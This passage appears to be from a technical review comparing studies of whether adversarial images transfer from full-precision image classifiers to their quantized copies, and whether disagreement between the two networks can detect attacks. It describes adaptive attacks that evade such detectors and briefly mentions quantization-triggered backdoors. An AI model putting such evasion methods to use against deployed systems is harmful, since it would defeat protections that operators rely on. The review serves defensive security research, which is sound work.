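For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and tested whether images altered to fool one also fooled the other. They used an attack called DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest point where the network changes its answer and stops there. The altered images transferred 7% of the time for LeNet5 and 60% for CifarNet. These are not necessarily the normal rates for separately trained networks, so a higher rate in another test is not necessarily due to inherited weights.

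However, the rate depends too much on the attack for that. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, and used several attacks to test whether inputs that fooled one network also fooled the others. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the network's error, up to a fixed limit on each pixel. Another was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The attacker can also require the network to give that wrong answer with high confidence.

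| Attack | Overall size of the change | Share that fooled a second network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, no extra confidence | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.9% |

The networks were the same in every row. As in Katzir and Elovici's experiments, attacks that stopped at the first wrong answer transferred poorly.

Zhao and colleagues chose attacks that transfer poorly because they wanted a lower limit on transfer. Their control therefore sets a low standard, and only for DeepFool. A copy could far exceed 7% and still share no more weaknesses with its original than two separately trained networks share under PGD.

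### Networks trained at each precision

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a 32-bit network and several 1- to 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At each low precision, they quantized only the weights in one network and both weights and activations in another. They attacked each network, tested the altered images on the others, and reported "very poor transferability".

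Their full results look less dramatic. The table gives the accuracy of networks with quantized weights and activations on images they made by attacking the 32-bit network with repeated gradient steps.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (the attacked network) | 89% | 7% | 96% | 5% |
| 4 bits | 88% | 26% | 95% | 53% |
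| 3 bits | 88% | 38% | 95% | 55% |
| 2 bits | 87% | 32% | 95% | 54% |
| 1 bit | 79% | 64% | 89% | 71% |

The attack transferred substantially on CIFAR-10, where the 4-bit network lost 70% of its correct answers, compared with 92% for the network under attack. Transfer was weaker on SVHN, where the 4-bit network lost 44%, and weakest to the 1-bit networks.

Attacks also transferred the other way. Those made on the 2-bit network reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 30%. Those made on the 1-bit network left the 32-bit network at 88%, but most of them also failed on the 1-bit network itself, which still scored 66%.

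The same images often fooled several networks. Of the one-step attacks that fooled the 32-bit network on CIFAR-10, 31% also fooled all four lower-precision networks. If those four had failed independently, the figure would have been at most about 15%, based on the published accuracies.

### How rounding can stop an attack

Bernhard and colleagues attribute the lost transfer to two mechanisms. One is value shift, in which rounding removes the difference between an ordinary image and an altered one.

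Suppose a network computes an intermediate value of 0.52 for an ordinary image and 0.60 for an altered one, and gives the wrong answer whenever the value exceeds 0.55, so the altered image fools it. A copy that rounds this value to the nearest quarter gets 0.50 for both images, so the attack has no effect on the copy. But rounding can also magnify a change. If a slightly stronger attack raises the value to 0.64, the copy rounds it to 0.75, and the change grows from 0.12 to 0.25.

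Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, found evidence of value shift inside real networks. Attacks made on a 32-bit ResNet-34 altered the internal values of 2- to 5-bit ResNet-34 networks much less than attacks made directly on those low-precision networks did.

The second mechanism is gradient misalignment, in which compression changes the gradient's direction. Many image networks contain a step that outputs the larger of two values. Suppose these values are 0.51 and 0.49 in the original network, and each depends on a different pixel. Only the first value affects the output, so the gradient points entirely along the first pixel. If compression changes the values to 0.50 and 0.52, the output rises only from 0.51 to 0.52, but the gradient now points entirely along the second pixel, perpendicular to the original gradient.

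An attack that raises the first value by 0.01 changes the original's output but not the copy's. An attack that raises it by 0.20 changes the original's output to 0.71 and the copy's to 0.70. Perpendicular gradients at the starting image therefore prevent transfer only when the change is small.

Bernhard and colleagues measured this misalignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found values close to 0 between gradients at different precisions. Part of the mismatch may come from how attackers calculate gradients for quantized networks. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase whose slope is zero on every step, so attack software substitutes an approximate slope.

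A cosine near 0 is also weak evidence that an attack on one network won't fool the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.1 is far above chance. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.12 between a 32-bit ResNet-34 and 16 other networks, yet a standard attack made on that ResNet-34 fooled seven other full-precision architectures 58% of the time on average.

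### Copies rounded after training

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested true copies, made by rounding trained networks to 16 or 8 bits. The networks were small enough for microcontrollers, the cheap chips in household and industrial devices. They attacked the 32-bit originals, rounded the altered images to match each copy's precision, and tested the copies on them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The size of the image changes is the published total divided by the number of pixel values.

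| Attack on the original | Average change, in 8-bit brightness steps | Original | 16-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Boundary attack | 0.7 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

DeepFool changed the average pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness step. The original photographs use 8-bit values, so rounding an altered photograph back to 8 bits erases any change smaller than half a step. Much of the 8-bit copy's apparent resistance to DeepFool may come from rounding the image rather than from compressing the network.

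That can't explain the 16-bit results, because 16-bit steps are 257 times finer. A 16-bit copy is almost the same network as the original, yet DeepFool left it 46% accurate. The likely reason is that DeepFool's images had barely crossed the line where the original changes its answer, so a tiny disturbance moved many of them back.

The boundary attack's results support this explanation. The attack starts with a large change and shrinks it as long as the image still fools the network, so it also finishes close to the line. Its average change was nearly as large as AutoAttack's, but its images transferred far worse. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and adjusts its own step sizes, was almost as effective against the copies as against the original. It left the 8-bit copies only 2% accurate at detecting people and 10% accurate at diagnosing coffee plant diseases.

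Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that attacks on full-precision networks transfer poorly to quantized ones. Most of the attacks they tried did transfer poorly, but a capable attacker would choose one of the exceptions.

Attacking the original sometimes fooled the copy more often than attacking the copy directly. The Square Attack tries random square patterns and keeps those that increase the network's error. One version of it left the 8-bit copy 82% accurate when used directly on the copy, but 30% accurate when used on the original and the resulting images were given to the copy. When rounding hides the effect of a small trial change, the attacker can't tell what to try next.

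Costa and Pinto also report a gradient cosine of 0.00 between the CIFAR-10 original and each copy, including the 16-bit one. This is hard to believe as a measure of how different the networks are, since their accuracies under AutoAttack were within a percentage point of each other. One possible cause is numerical error, which can change the direction of a gradient that is close to zero, as it is when a network is almost certain of its answer. For the coffee-plant networks, the same measurement gave 0.99.

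### Devices, patches and transformers

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that works without seeing inside either network. They fed 50,000 images to a network on a small device and used its outputs to train a stand-in. They then altered images to fool the stand-in and tried them on the real network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit version and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the full-precision version.

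The two drops are nearly equal, which is evidence against Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Several rival attacks that query the network directly did work much less well on 8-bit networks. The researchers trained stand-ins for both versions, so the two figures may come from different altered images. If so, the figures would show that both versions are vulnerable, but not that the same image fools both.

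Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, studied adversarial patches, small, conspicuous patterns placed on part of an image. They made the patches using 32-bit networks and tested them on quantized ones. They rounded two of the networks, the vision transformers Swin-S and DeiT-B, to 8 bits after training. Under one patch attack, the success rate was 90–94% on the 32-bit originals and 62–65% on the 8-bit copies. This is the main exception to the pattern in Costa and Pinto's results, because a strong attack lost nearly a third of its success on a true 8-bit copy.

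For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the success rate of the largest patches fell from 99% at 32 bits to 56% at 2 bits. Across the ImageNet tests, the 2-bit rates ranged from 50% to 66%. Only some CIFAR-10 tests had 2-bit rates above 70%, although Guesmi and colleagues write in their abstract that patches succeed more than 70% of the time at 2 bits.

Patches can transfer between networks that don't share weights. One made on a ResNet-20 fooled a 32-bit ResNet-56 84% of the time and a 2-bit ResNet-56 75% of the time. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that a patch creates a strong local pattern that many architectures respond to in the same way, whereas the effect of a faint change spread over the whole image depends more on the details of one network.

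An attacker who controls the training can decide whether the two networks fail together. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes experiments with backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input. An ordinary backdoor worked 94.9% of the time at 32 bits and more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. In another network, trained so that its backdoor would activate only after quantization, the trigger also worked more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. Backdoor triggers differ from the usual adversarial examples because the attacker plants the weakness instead of finding it.

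### Does shared ancestry explain the disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues tested compressed copies of a trained network, but Bernhard and colleagues seem to have trained a new network at each precision. They used methods that quantize during training, and they describe training the 32-bit network and "various quantized neural networks" without saying that any started from the 32-bit weights. If none did, their results measure transfer between separately trained networks and provide little evidence about transfer between a network and its compressed copy.

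Their transfer rates fit this reading. Ravikumar and colleagues used PGD with almost the same limit on pixel changes, and found that between 49% and 98% of the altered images transferred between full-precision CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. The rate depended on the architecture and training method. The 70% loss in Bernhard and colleagues' 4-bit network falls within that range, so 4-bit quantization may have added no protection beyond that of separate training. The lower rates on SVHN have no such comparison.

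The size of the changes also suggests that inheritance matters. AutoAttack transferred almost completely to Costa and Pinto's 8-bit copy with an overall change of 0.17. The attack in Bernhard and colleagues' table used changes about seven times as large but transferred less well. The comparison is imperfect because AutoAttack is a more powerful method and 8-bit compression is milder than 4-bit.

Yang and colleagues tested a single attack, with a larger limit on pixel changes, across six precisions on ImageNet. The table shows how often it fooled ResNet-34 networks.

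| Attacked network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | 100% | 99% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | 87% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | 83% | 82% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |

The first row drops by 20 points between 8 and 5 bits and then stays almost level, whereas a gradual effect of precision would make it decline steadily. The second row shows the reverse pattern. The networks therefore behave like two groups, one with 32 and 8 bits and the other with 5 to 2 bits, as they would if the low-precision networks shared a training history that the 32-bit network did not. Attacks on the 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled the low-precision ResNet-34s hardly more often than attacks on a ResNet-18 did.

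Yang and colleagues also found that attacks developed on a 2-bit network can work better against an unknown architecture. Attacks developed on the 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled ResNet-18 networks of various precisions 94% of the time on average, compared with 86% for those developed on the 32-bit version. They then trained a 2-bit network for one more pass, alternating between rounded and full-precision activations. This raised the same attack's average success rate against the seven full-precision architectures from 58% to 79%. An attacker can therefore prepare for differences in precision without knowing the target's precision.

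Ancestry can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool often failed even against a 16-bit copy. Attack strength matters at least as much. Quantizing the activations matters mainly at the lowest precision. In Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attacks on the 32-bit network left the 4-bit networks 26% accurate with quantized activations and 27% accurate without. For the 1-bit networks, the figures were 64% and 28%. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the effects of quantizing weights or activations varied too much between datasets and architectures for them to offer general advice.

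The results also seem to conflict partly because the studies use different measures. An accuracy of 26% under attack is a large drop for a network that scored 88% on ordinary images. The table below puts the results on a more similar scale. Where a study reported accuracy, the table shows the percentage of correct answers that the attack turned wrong. Otherwise, it shows the reported success rate of the attack.

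| Relation between the networks | Study | Direction | Attack | Attacked network | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, rounded only | Costa and Pinto | 32 to 16 bits | DeepFool | 93% | 48% |
| Copy, rounded only | Costa and Pinto | 32 to 8 bits | DeepFool | 93% | 10% |
| Copy, rounded only | Costa and Pinto | 32 to 8 bits | AutoAttack | 92% | 89% |
| Copy, rounded only | Guesmi and colleagues, transformers | 32 to 8 bits | Patch | 90–94% | 62–65% |
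| Copy, retrained | Zhao and colleagues | Both directions, pruned or quantized | Gradient steps, DeepFool | Curves only | Transfer weaker at extremes |
| Unclear | Yang and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 32 to 8 bits | Gradient steps | 100% | 99% |
| Unclear | Yang and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 32 to 2 bits | Gradient steps | 100% | 77% |
| Unclear | Yang and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 2 to 32 bits | Gradient steps | 100% | 87% |
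| Unclear | Guesmi and colleagues, ResNet-34 | 32 to 2 bits | Patch | 99% | 56% |
| Unclear | Huckelberry and colleagues | Stand-in to each version | PGD | Not given | 55% at 8 bits, 53% at 32 |
| Probably separate | Bernhard and colleagues | 32 to 4 bits | Gradient steps | 92% | 70% |
| Probably separate | Bernhard and colleagues | 2 to 32 bits | Gradient steps | 93% | 66% |
| Separate, uncompressed | Ravikumar and colleagues, ResNet-18 | One seed to another | PGD | 100% | 90% |
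| Separate, uncompressed | Ravikumar and colleagues, ResNet-18 | One seed to another | DeepFool | 100% | 6% |

For copies that were only rounded, all the figures come from attacks made on the original and tested on the copy. Zhao and colleagues' curves suggest that attacks made on the copy fool the original about as well under moderate compression, but their copies had been retrained at length. A better test of inheritance would attack one original with a strong method, then test the same images on its copy and on a separately trained network of the same precision. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this with their two random starts, but they used DeepFool for that comparison, and its attacks transfer poorly even between nearly identical networks.

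## Can disagreement between the two networks reveal an attack?

Disagreement can reveal an attack that fools only one of the two networks. It helps much less against an attacker who knows both are running, because they can look for an altered image that both networks misclassify in the same way. A detector that applies the same idea to images caught 85% of standard attacks on colour photographs, but missed every attack that researchers designed to evade it.

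### False alarms and misses

The simplest detector runs both networks on every input and raises an alarm when their labels differ. It raises a false alarm when the networks disagree about an ordinary input, and it misses an attack that leads both to the same wrong label. If an attack leads them to different wrong labels, the detector still raises the alarm.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 100 of which are attacks that fool the original network. Here an attack transfers if the compressed copy gives the same wrong label.

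| Ordinary images on which the networks disagree | Attacks that transfer | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 792 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 8% | 90% | 792 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 99 | 90 | 10 | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 99 | 10 | 90 | 9% |

The disagreement rate on ordinary images determines how many false alarms occur, and the transfer rate determines how many attacks are missed. These rates are realistic. In the ResNet50 pair that Hao and colleagues tested, exactly one network was wrong on about 8% of images, while Tian and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 pair disagreed on less than 1%. Transfer rates of 10% and 90% are close to what DeepFool and AutoAttack achieved against Costa and Pinto's 8-bit copy.

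Comparing the two networks is useful only if attacks cause disagreement much more often than ordinary images do. When 90% of attacks transfer, the comparison catches ten of the 100 attacks. That is hardly better than an alarm that went off at random on 8% of images, which would catch about eight.

A designer can't easily reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. A copy that follows the original more closely causes fewer false alarms, but attacks are also more likely to transfer to it. False alarms have some value, because at least one network must be wrong whenever their labels differ.

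Many detectors compare the networks' output probabilities instead of their labels. If both networks choose "cat", but one gives it a probability of 95% and the other 55%, the gap may be suspicious. The designer chooses how large a gap triggers the alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

### A filter made from five networks

Bernhard and colleagues built a filter from their 32-bit network and four networks with 1- to 4-bit weights and activations. The filter outputs a prediction only when enough of the five networks agree, with a threshold of four for CIFAR-10 and five for SVHN.

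They may have chosen different rules because the networks agreed less often on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. When the 32-bit network classified a CIFAR-10 image correctly, the other four were all correct only 75% of the time, so requiring all five to agree would have left nearly 30% of ordinary images without an answer. On SVHN, the other four were all correct 90% of the time.

With these rules, the filter answered 87% of the ordinary images in each dataset. On CIFAR-10, 90% of its answers were correct, barely more than the 32-bit network's 89% on all images. The filter therefore correctly classified only about 78% of all ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

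Bernhard and colleagues then attacked the 32-bit network and gave the altered images to the filter. Their main score is the share of images that the filter either left unanswered or still classified correctly. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, this score was 60%. We can also separate these two groups of images using their published figures. SPSA, the last attack in the table, uses a network's outputs rather than its weights to estimate the most damaging changes to an image.

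| CIFAR-10 images | No answer | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 78% | 9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| SPSA | 32% | 9% | 59% |

The filter withheld an answer two to four times as often on attacked images as on ordinary ones, so disagreement was some evidence of an attack. But in two of the three attacks, the filter still gave a wrong answer on more than half the images. It did better on SVHN, where it withheld an answer on 85% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 78% of the SPSA images.

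Bernhard and colleagues seem to have trained each network separately, so a filter made from one network and its compressed copies would probably perform worse than theirs did. They concede that their filter is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements its network, and they suggest using it alongside other protections.

### A vote among three networks

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) used networks of different precision to vote instead of to raise an alarm. They combined one 32-bit network, which they expected to classify ordinary images better, with two networks of at most 4 bits, which they expected to resist attacks better. They trained all three from different random starts so that the networks' errors would differ. The two small networks add less than 25% to the computation and storage of a single 32-bit network.

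Like the alarm, the vote works only if the other networks still classify an input correctly when an attack fools one of them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | One 32-bit network | Three networks voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| One gradient step | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| PGD | 10.7% | 13.6% |
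| Average of the four attacks | 11.6% | 26.8% |

More than half of the average gain comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Sen and colleagues ran for only 50 steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls even 1,000 steps rather few for this attack.

Accuracy was 24.6% under the repeated gradient steps and 13.6% under PGD, which is almost the same attack except that it starts from a randomly altered image. If that small change explains the drop, much of the apparent resistance probably depended on details of the attack.

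*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* supports this. Its attack reduced the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%, using changes to the images less than a third as large as those Sen and colleagues had allowed.

Some evidence suggested that mixing precisions helped against a weak attack. On MNIST, a single gradient step left one 32-bit network 14% accurate, a group of three 32-bit networks 31%, a group of three low-precision networks 57% and the mixed group 67%. But on ImageNet, Guesmi and colleagues found that low-precision networks resist small changes to an image better than a 32-bit network and then lose accuracy faster as the changes grow. An advantage measured with a weak attack may therefore not hold against a stronger one.

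### Comparing images or architectures instead

A detector can also compare the answers one network gives for different versions of the same image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, gave a network the original picture and simplified copies with fewer colour levels or smoothed pixels. Their system raised an alarm if the output probabilities differed by more than a threshold. It detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary pictures. The attacks did not account for the detector.

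He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then designed attacks to evade the detector and succeeded on every image they tried. The detector treats a larger difference between the outputs as more suspicious, but on CIFAR-10 the difference averaged 0.168 for their altered pictures and 0.225 for ordinary ones.

He et al. also combined three unrelated detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. These detectors also failed together. Images made to evade one of them also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Evading all three required changes only about 60% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network, and people still could not see them.

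In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues trained two networks with different architectures, a VGG16 and a ResNet50, separately on CIFAR-10. They then trained a small classifier to recognise attacks from the two networks' outputs. It detected 91% to 97% of attacks, depending on the method.

The test favoured the detector, because each attack targeted only one of the networks and stopped enlarging the change once that network made a mistake. As the transfer experiments showed, such attacks often fail on a second network. Monteiro and colleagues also argue against making the second network by removing parts of the first, because the two would share most of their structure and similar attacks would work on both. This argument applies directly to a pruned copy. For similar reasons, *Stochastic Combinatorial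 Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) pairs a classifier with a network that is trained in a fundamentally different way, learning to judge how similar images are.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

When inputs arrive at random, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the risk depends on how often the versions fail together. If two programs both fail on one input in a billion, a system that runs both will rarely encounter that input, but an attacker who finds it can submit it as often as they like.

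We can write the difference using the earlier notation, in which F(x) is 1 if the original network fails on input x and C(x) is 1 if the compressed network does. For random inputs, the joint failure rate is

E[F(x) × C(x)].

Under attack, it becomes

E[max over δ of F(x + δ) × C(x + δ)],

where δ is any change the attacker may make. The second rate counts an image as a failure if even one permitted change defeats both networks.

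Independence protects against random inputs much better than against chosen ones. Suppose an attacker can choose among a million altered versions of a picture, and each network independently misclassifies 1% of them. A random version defeats both networks only once in 10,000 tries, but about 100 versions defeat both, and the attacker needs only one. (The networks must also give the same wrong label to avoid an alarm, which would reduce the number further.)

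In this example, a third independent network would leave about one version that defeats all three. But real pictures can be altered in far more ways. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions has more than 1,400 digits. At the same 1% failure rate, it would take more than 700 independent networks to bring the expected number of shared failures below one. An attacker would still have to find such a version, but could use gradients to choose which changes to try.

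Xu and colleagues point out that an alarm can also reveal failed attempts, which helps the defender. If each attempt has a 90% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker will cause nine alarms on average before the first success, and the operator may have blocked the attacker by then. This works only if the attacker has to experiment on the live system and ordinary false alarms don't hide the attempts. An attacker who has both networks can test images in private and submit only one that works.

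An attacker may also want the networks to disagree. Hao and colleagues found that attacks can target the compressed network alone. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies related failures in models that handle images and text. Running both networks on every input would expose many such attacks, but an operator who runs only the compressed network would not see the disagreement.

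### How plausible are near-perfect detection rates?

Detecting attacks sounds easier than classifying attacked images correctly, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector labels an ordinary picture correctly and, for every change up to size ε, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. We could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large:

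1. Give the detector a picture that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2. If it raises no alarm, use its label.
2. If it does raise an alarm, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture that raises none. At least one exists, because the unaltered picture is within that distance.
3. Use the label of the picture found. It lies within ε of the unaltered picture, so the label must be right.

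The search would take far too long in practice. But researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation on each image, so a detector that implies such a classifier is possible deserves suspicion.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be more robust than any known at the time. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the implied accuracy under attack was at least 67%, while the best known classifier reached 54%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and assumed that other attacks would do no better.

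A detector can pass this test and still fail to detect attacks. In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth and colleagues proposed comparing a network's outputs before and after adding random noise to the image. Their claim was one of the two that Tramèr found plausible, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already reduced the detection rate from 71% to zero. It explains that standard attacks tend to produce images that leave the network either unusually uncertain or unusually confident, and that an informed attacker can avoid both signs.

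The same questions apply to a recent detector that seems similar to the one considered here but compresses the input images, using JPEG2000, rather than the network's weights. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) describes comparing a "compressed/uncompressed neural network pair", in which the second network is the first one after further training on compressed images. For each input, the system measures how far each network's internal responses differ from those typical of each class, and raises an alarm if the two sets of measurements disagree too much.

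They report detecting 97% to 100% of seven kinds of attack on three datasets. However, they set the alarm threshold so that every ordinary test image would pass, which guaranteed no false alarms on those images. They tested only standard attacks.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report no false alarms and no misses for single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, but Tramèr's method gives a reason to doubt those figures. The method adds the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary error rate to get an upper limit on how often a detector fails. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's network was wrong on 8.6% of ordinary images. If their detector worked as well against every attack of that size, it would imply a classifier at least 91% accurate under changes of up to 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 85% under changes of up to two steps.

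Other recent detectors don't need a second network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a single network, and its tests include attacks designed to evade the detector. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested its detector on a single ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. The detector ranked an image attacked with AutoAttack as more suspicious than an ordinary one 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

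For a detector that only compares labels, this score is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of ordinary inputs it lets through. In the worked example with 8% disagreement, the score is 0.91 when 10% of attacks transfer and 0.51 when 90% do.
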